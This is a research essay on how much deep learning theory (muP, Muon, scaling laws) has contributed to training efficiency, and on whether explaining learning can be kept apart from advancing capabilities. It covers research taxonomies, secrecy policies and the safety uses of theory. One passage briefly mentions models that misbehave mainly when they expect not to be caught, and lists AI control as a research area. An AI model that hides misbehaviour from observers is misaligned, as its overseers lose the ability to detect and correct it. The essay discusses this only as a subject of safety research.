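In every case where theory came first and a large training run followed, the run came within two years of the recipe. For Muon and constrained hyper-connections, it took less than six months. These lags are weak evidence of how quickly a typical recipe spreads, because they exclude methods that nobody adopted. A method's inventors also often did the first large run themselves, as DeepSeek did with constrained hyper-connections.

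The first lag depends heavily on which earlier work one counts from. Muon appeared one month after the paper by Bernstein and Newhouse, but nine years after Carlson and colleagues derived the same update. For muP, the lag is between one and two years from Yang and Hu's classification, six years from the signal-propagation papers of 2016 and 28 years from Neal's result on infinitely wide networks. The short lags in the table therefore measure only the last step. Someone deciding whether to fund theory would care more about the long lags, because most of the earlier steps had no obvious use at the time.

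### Strict and loose counts

Between one and three cases qualify under a strict rule that theory must have come first and the recipe must now be widely used. The formulas for starting weights clearly qualify. muP and Muon probably do too, though their use in the largest commercial runs remains unclear. Noise-based batch sizes, Schedule-Free training and sharpness-aware minimisation don't qualify, because none has become standard.

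Even these three are open to argument. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls muP "the main (or only) concrete application of deep learning theory", and treats the rules for starting weights as heuristic calculations that are much less sophisticated than the later work. On that view, only muP counts. Muon is open to question because Simon and colleagues say it is fundamentally unclear why some optimisers, such as Muon, work better than others. If the theory doesn't explain Muon's success, it may have led to the right update for the wrong reason.

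Under a loose rule, a method counts if theory led to it, justified it or improved it. All eleven methods pass, but the test is too easy, because theorists can keep looking for a justification of any popular method until they find one.

Neither count gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many theories to divide by. Theory came first in six of the eleven cases, and generalisation bounds, the neural tangent kernel, the information bottleneck and central flows add at least four theories that produced no standard recipe. Three successes out of ten would be a rate of 30 per cent. The rate falls to about 6 per cent if generalisation bounds are counted as many theories, one for each of the more than 40 measures that Jiang and colleagues tested.

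Both figures are probably too high, since they leave out theories that attracted little attention. Researchers remember muP because it worked, and they often don't publish a derivation that fails its first small test. Secrecy could bias the count in either direction, because companies may be using muP without saying so and may also have abandoned other theoretical recipes without reporting it.

### The gains beside the pace of progress

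Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and tokens gives a lower loss each year. The computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

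At this rate, the speedup that Wen and colleagues measured for Muon, which made training 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, is worth between one and four months of progress. Moonshot estimated that Muon nearly halves the computation, which would be worth about eight months. Either would be a good result for a single optimiser, but sustaining this rate for a decade takes many such improvements or a few much larger ones.

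The pace is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, close to the range from Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a different method and gives about 9 times a year for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates from 3 to 40. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a central rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year, and describes the existing estimates as differing by an order of magnitude. Even similar rates may not be comparable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* identifies three similar headline rates that describe different things, two about training models and one about running them.

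Ho and colleagues could not credit individual innovations or separate better algorithms from better data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time to estimate how much each contributed. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together made a transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before transformers, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. The combined speed-up from several new methods may therefore be smaller than the product of their advertised speed-ups.

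Most of the historical gain came from something else. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Suppose the reducible part of the loss (the part that more training can remove) falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, where C is computation. To match a transformer, the LSTM then needs computation proportional to C^(b/a), so the transformer's advantage grows as

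C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20 per cent larger than a, a million times more computation makes the advantage 16 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 times for those of 2023. This is how they divide the total gain at the 2023 scale:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
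| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The other changes include normalisation, optimisers and mixtures of experts, and engineers found most of these without theory. Up to 2023, theory's direct contribution to measured training efficiency was therefore at most a small part of that factor of 2.6. The estimate is weakly supported, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out Muon, which came later. The study's total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues obtained by extending their trend over about a decade, and better data or lesser-known methods may explain some of the difference.

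The measured rate of improvement also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. If developers keep training larger mixtures of experts, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays about twice that of ordinary transformers at every size.

Data may matter more than any of the training methods in the table. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from September 2026, compares the move from GPT-2's training recipe to OLMo-2's with the improvement in public datasets over roughly the same years. The recipe changes include better optimisers, normalisation and starting weights, where theory has contributed most. Most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, on what the essay calls a naive interpretation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress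 may come from better data.

### Scaling laws: a large gain without an explanation

The better balance between model size and data came from fitted curves. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws for language models in 2020, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The constants A, B, α and β come from measurements.

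Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less data. Minimising L under this constraint gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Hoffmann's group found that α and β are nearly equal, which means N and D should grow at the same rate. An engineer with 100 times more computation should train a model ten times larger on ten times more data. Kaplan's group had recommended spending more of the increase on the model and less on data. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's group got the exponents wrong because their models were small, they left out the embedding parameters and they used the same warm-up length for every run.

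Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance between model size and training data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, while Ho and colleagues estimate a factor between 2 and 4. Both figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule, which is uncertain for many models. Even so, the correction probably saved more computation per run than any method in the table of theory-related recipes. Hoffmann's group applied it immediately by using the new balance to train their own large model, Chinchilla.

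These laws have no accepted explanation. One proposal is that the data lies on a surface with d dimensions. A model with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the error depends on the width of a patch, it falls as a power of N, and falls more slowly when d is large. Other proposals start from power laws in the tasks themselves, or from the way networks pack many features into a limited number of units. Simon and colleagues note that the observed exponents don't look like the simple fractions expected from elementary arguments about dimension. They think the decisive test of a theory is whether it can predict the exponents before anyone measures them.

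Scaling laws are therefore a strong argument that progress does not require explanation. The mistake in Kaplan's version shows the risk of relying on a fit alone, since the curve matched the models his group had trained but was a poor guide to training larger ones. A theory might have exposed the mistake earlier, but only if it could have predicted the exponents.

### Savings that speed tests miss

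Estimates of algorithmic progress count the arithmetic in a successful training run, so they miss savings in time. By this measure, the large batches that Goyal and colleagues used on ImageNet were slightly worse than small ones, since total GPU time rose from 232 hours to 256, but they let an engineer try a new idea every hour instead of every day.

Gundlach and colleagues also leave out the compute needed for tuning. They tuned the learning rate for each type of network and fitted a curve to show how it changed with size. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that every network already had the well-chosen learning rate that muP is meant to provide, so even a rule that predicted every learning rate perfectly would have shown no gain.

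muP's value is easier to see in the cost of the search. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one additional trial at full size would have cost about 14 times as much as the entire search on the small proxy. The benchmark results are harder to interpret. In *Tensor Programs V*, the model tuned through the proxy scored 72.0 on HellaSwag without examples in the prompt, compared with 66.7 for a new run with the original settings. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it did worse than that run when the prompt contained several examples, with 74.7 against 77.1. muP clearly made the search cheaper, but these scores don't show a consistent gain from the settings it found.

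Speed tests also leave out the risk of failure. Suppose a method reduces the chance of losing an entire run from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. It would save an average of 44 million dollars on a run that costs 490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A 1.1-times speed-up would save about as much, but a test that compares only finished runs would show no benefit from the reduced risk. Gundlach and colleagues say that some normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules improve efficiency modestly but bring real gains in stability.

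The percentages in that example are invented, because developers rarely report how often their large runs fail. Without actual failure rates, nobody can say how much the constraint on hyper-connections or the cap on Kimi K2's attention scores is worth.

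## Can explaining learning be kept apart from improving it?

People who worry about the risks of AI often distinguish alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from capabilities research, which aims to make them more powerful. Many want alignment to advance faster than capabilities. Theories of learning are hard to place because most theorists wanted to understand training, but some of their results helped engineers train better models. Arguments about such work often mix up what the researcher intended, what the researcher found and who can use it, even though the same paper can look harmless by one of these standards and risky by another.

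### Going by the researcher's motive

The simplest rule is that research counts as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI systems aligned. One participant in an online discussion defended this rule, arguing that people usually state their motives openly, while nobody can reliably judge the long-term effects of their own work. But under this rule, a company that trains a more powerful model to study its safety is doing alignment research.

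It is hard to predict what a theory will lead to from the motives behind it. Poole and colleagues wanted to know how random networks transform their inputs, and their work became part of the background to muP. Jamie Simon was lead author on the 2026 position paper that presents theory as good for safety, and also co-wrote the 2023 paper on spectral norms that connects muP with the ideas behind Muon.

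A researcher's motive matters more in the last step, when theory is turned into a recipe. McCandlish, He, Yang, De and Smith all looked for practical uses of their own results, and some of the recipes would have arrived later if they hadn't. But even if a theorist has no interest in faster training, one reader who wants it is enough. Bernstein and Newhouse mostly reinterpreted existing optimisers, and Jordan had a new one, Muon, working within about a month.

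### Effects that are hard to predict

Sorting research by its effects doesn't work well either, according to Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*. Important discoveries tend to connect subjects in ways that become clear only during the work. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and eventually found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Richard Ngo expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too, and gives examples of alignment work that has improved capabilities or plausibly will:

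- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, makes language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks coherently.
- Models that criticise other models' answers can catch misbehaviour. They have also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had a rating of "flawless", so they could help developers produce better data.
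- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, lets people inspect a model's reasoning. It also lets them steer the model by changing its activations, which can bring out more capable behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful, with Paul Christiano, who has defended work on human feedback. Ngo also thinks most machine learning research shouldn't count as either alignment or capabilities research, because it improves narrow products.

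The history of deep learning theory supports Ngo's view about individual results. Nobody reading a paper on random networks in 2016 could have foreseen that it would lead to a table of learning rates for Adam. Spectral norms predicted test error badly but later helped researchers design optimisers. The neural tangent kernel never became a training method, but it helped produce TRAK, which traces a model's outputs back to its training data and could help people audit the model.

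The uses of a whole subject look easier to predict. Nearly all the recipes from theory control the size of some quantity, and they made training faster, cheaper or more reliable. None made it easier to control a model's goals. In 2016, someone could reasonably have guessed that studying signal propagation would help training, if it helped anything, without knowing how.

### Whether understanding and power grow together

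Some people make a stronger claim than Ngo. In a 2023 forum debate about whether to publish interpretability research, one participant argued that people's ability to align a network and to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. This person had in mind a very high level of understanding, which for the Go-playing program AlphaGo would mean knowing the algorithm well enough to write it out by hand and discard the network. On this view, tools that made such understanding possible would probably improve capabilities a lot, while weaker tools would be safe to publish but wouldn't help much with alignment.

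The participant compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into one part for making bombs and another for making reactors. They also thought that getting a powerful AI system to pursue a chosen goal is probably harder than building the system, so anyone who solved alignment would have worked out most of how to build powerful AI in the process.

Another participant replied that people who aren't trying to get more out of gradient descent probably won't do so by accident, since many others are trying and find it hard.

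Understanding how training works and improving it have often happened separately. Batch normalisation made training much faster, though its inventors' explanation was probably wrong. A fitted curve that nobody can fully explain led to a better balance between model size and data. Central flows describe full-batch training very accurately but haven't produced a standard recipe. So in the current state of knowledge, the relationship between understanding and improvement can't be close to proportional.

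These cases don't test the part of the claim about alignment, because none of the theories has produced an alignment method. They also involve far less understanding than the AlphaGo example would require. The claim could still be right about much better theories or tools.

### Studying how models think

Ngo proposes sorting research by what it studies. He favours work on the worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour that may appear mainly when a model expects not to be caught, over work on average performance. He also favours studying a model's cognition, meaning its internal representations and goals, over studying only its behaviour. He borrows this distinction from psychology, where researchers such as B. F. Skinner once held that science could deal only with behaviour. Later researchers found they could not explain language or animal societies that way.

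Together, these preferences give a table, with Ngo's central example of each type:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Learning from human feedback | Resistance to hostile inputs |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight (helping people judge work they can't easily check) | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) |
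| Science of cognition | Interpretability based on concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised agents) |

Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of his chart and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. He places optimisation science next to scaling. He expects most work on understanding optimisers to be useful mainly for designing better ones, and less useful for understanding trained models.

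Most of the recipes from theory fit this prediction, including muP, Muon and the learning-rate schedules. But muP shows that the distinction can't simply be between a network's behaviour and its internals, because the theory behind muP is about how much internal features change during training. It doesn't describe what those features represent, and Ngo's distinction works only if "cognition" includes what they represent.

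A reader who reviewed Ngo's post suggests different criteria. The reader prefers research that explains an underlying mechanism, and points out that a study of a model's internals can still be superficial if it finds only that changing some parameter improves performance. The reader also asks for methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable, for precise mathematical statements, and for theories of agents that apply to humans as well as AI, since people are often confused about what they want.

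muP explains a mechanism and does so precisely, so it meets two of these criteria, but its main use is still in training. Constrained hyper-connections even come with a guarantee, but the failure that it helps prevent is a ruined training run, which is a problem for the developer and not for the public. Scientific quality therefore doesn't keep a theory away from capabilities. The reviewer accepts that much of this research has both uses, but argues that superficial or fragile methods are often good enough to advance capabilities and probably not good enough for alignment.

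Of the ways of sorting research considered so far, subject matter works best. Someone who wanted to study learning while adding as little as possible to capabilities would do better to ask what a network has learned than how to make it learn faster. The evidence for this is limited, though, because all eleven cases are about training and don't show how often studying a network's cognition leads to stronger models.

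### Keeping results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to control who could use its results. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

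Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the research only in outline in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that part of it sought new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would be transparent and easy to align from the start. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It wasn't trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency, and Soares expected most outsiders to find the work academic. According to Ngo, MIRI kept the work secret because it thought it might advance capabilities.

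Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences, but it has generated very little. In a 2024 update, MIRI says its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was an engineering-heavy research programme. It then spent several years exploring other options, and the update makes policy and communications its new priority. As long as the details stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the policy held back something dangerous or something that would never have worked.

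Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, took a more gradual position than the MIRI announcement. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the growth of a field he wanted to see grow. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make them safe. He thought they should then keep their work private, perhaps sharing it within a network of people at different organisations who had promised not to use it to build stronger models. He thought it much more important to keep research that openly aims at capabilities private.

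Readers raised several problems with this. One argued that secrecy does more harm than it seems to, because interpretability partly involves building tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them and complain. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their own models. Another worried that cautious researchers would fall behind, leaving the strongest systems to people who expect no trouble with alignment. A third passed on the argument that trial and error gets more expensive as models get larger, so capabilities researchers may start looking for ideas in places they used to ignore. That applies to theory as well, so the small gains from theory in the past might be a poor guide to the future.

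In the same year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case which interpretability results to publish, by weighing the benefit to alignment against the benefit to capabilities. This is sensible, but the history of muP suggests that the benefit to capabilities becomes clear only late. The 2016 papers on signal propagation would have passed almost any such test, though by 2022 anyone could see that a method for tuning large language models would help people build them. By the time a result is clearly worth withholding, much of what others need to rediscover it may already be public.

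### If muP had stayed secret in 2022

If Yang, Hu and colleagues had withheld *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and Hu's 2020 classification would still have been public, including muP for plain gradient descent. But other people would have lacked the rules for Adam, the procedure of tuning a small proxy, and the evidence that this procedure works for large models.

Deriving the rules for Adam takes about a page of algebra, so the main obstacle would have been thinking to look for them. Some people outside Yang's group were well placed to do so. Simon and colleagues credit both Yang's group and Bordelon and colleagues with extending the approach to depth in 2023, although the 2022 paper was available to Bordelon's group by then. Someone would probably have published an equivalent recipe within a year or two.

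Engineers could also have managed without the derivation. DeepSeek did so for its 2024 language model, using a fitted learning-rate law. Such a law would have missed muP's separate rule for the embeddings, but it would still have been good enough for many purposes.

Withholding the 2020 paper as well would probably have caused a longer delay. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes Yang's work as a non-obvious extension of the earlier theory of shallow networks. A reader of the post recommends another approach, by Roberts and Yaida, in which feature learning appears as an effect of finite width. Theorists might have reached similar rules from that approach, but it could easily have taken longer than fitting a curve. Yet there was much less reason for secrecy in 2020, because the paper reported only small experiments and offered no way to tune a large model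 using little compute.

The delay would also have affected some developers more than others. OpenAI staff helped write the 2022 paper, so one of the leading developers would have had the method anyway. Secrecy would mainly have kept it from smaller and more open groups, such as Cerebras and the MiniCPM team. The secrecy might not have lasted, because developers who release a model usually release its configuration files too, and those can reveal muP's multipliers, as they apparently did for Grok-2.

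The GPT-3 experiment gives a rough upper limit on the effect. The model tuned with muP did about as well on most benchmarks as one with nearly twice as many parameters. If muP accounted for the whole gain, a developer without it would have needed nearly twice the computation, which equals about eight months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the comparison had several flaws and developers had other ways to tune their models. Even the full effect would have lasted only until someone found a replacement for muP.

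So withholding muP in 2022 would have achieved little. Its rules fit in a small table and its key ideas were already in print. Secrecy might achieve more for a result that depends on rare data or very large experiments, because others would find it harder to reproduce. Most theory is more like muP, since it needs little equipment and anyone with the right training can check it.

### What a theory of training could do for safety

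If secrecy achieves so little, it may be better to ask whether theory's benefits will justify its side effects. Simon and colleagues think they will. They argue that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that people can't easily regulate a technology they can't clearly describe. A theory would identify the quantities that matter in a large model, which could help with reliability and oversight.

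They also hope that theory will support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the features and algorithms inside a trained network. Its researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and sits in particular parts of the network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when and why these assumptions hold. It could also explain how a mechanism forms, as evolution explains an organ's shape.

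They also argue that AI systems that do research themselves may come to understand deep learning better than people do. Humans will still need to check these systems, unless we are willing to let them police themselves, and a theory that humans can follow would give people somewhere to start.

All of this is possible, but the same paper lists faster training and better performance for a given amount of computing among its practical goals. It also answers five common objections to the search for a theory, and none of them is that success might speed up progress in AI capabilities. The safety case is incomplete because it describes the benefits without comparing them with the most obvious risk.

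Critics also doubt the benefits. *Quick Paper Review* points out that this kind of theory isn't meant to explain the algorithms a particular network has learned, so people couldn't use it to audit a model. A commenter on the reviewer's later post objected that muP only finds settings that keep activations at a stable size. The reviewer agreed that muP by itself isn't relevant to safety, except perhaps by discouraging people from using the neural tangent kernel as a model of real networks.

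The reviewer thinks much simpler mathematics has been more productive. Toy models of superposition are tiny networks that show how a layer can store more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. They led to variants of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates overlapping features. According to the reviewer, at least one leading developer uses such tools in production. The toy models were built to explain what networks represent, which again suggests that a theory's subject matters more than its sophistication.

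Timaeus, a research organisation founded in October 2023, is trying to apply singular learning theory directly to safety. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded the theory, which relates what a model learns to the shape of its loss near a solution. At its launch, Timaeus acknowledged that progress in the theory might speed up capabilities. It promised to seek advice and to have institutional arrangements for handling the risk in place by the end of its first research sprint.

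Timaeus has since published a series of papers. They used a measure of complexity from the theory to show that small transformers learn in distinct stages, including some that don't show up in the loss curve. In one task, models first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorised answers, which the theory explained as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. By early 2025 the organisation had grown from four people to eight and could apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. It reached that scale partly by borrowing techniques from adaptive optimisers, so work on faster training had made safety research easier.

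Planned applications of singular learning theory include a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to test whether a model passes an evaluation by memorising or by generalising. If it works, the project would clearly benefit safety, but the same knowledge could help a developer choose data that makes a model generalise better. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. The science of heat also taught engineers how to get more work out of the same coal. The paper suggests that a deep enough theory of learning could eventually give people precise control over what AI systems can do.
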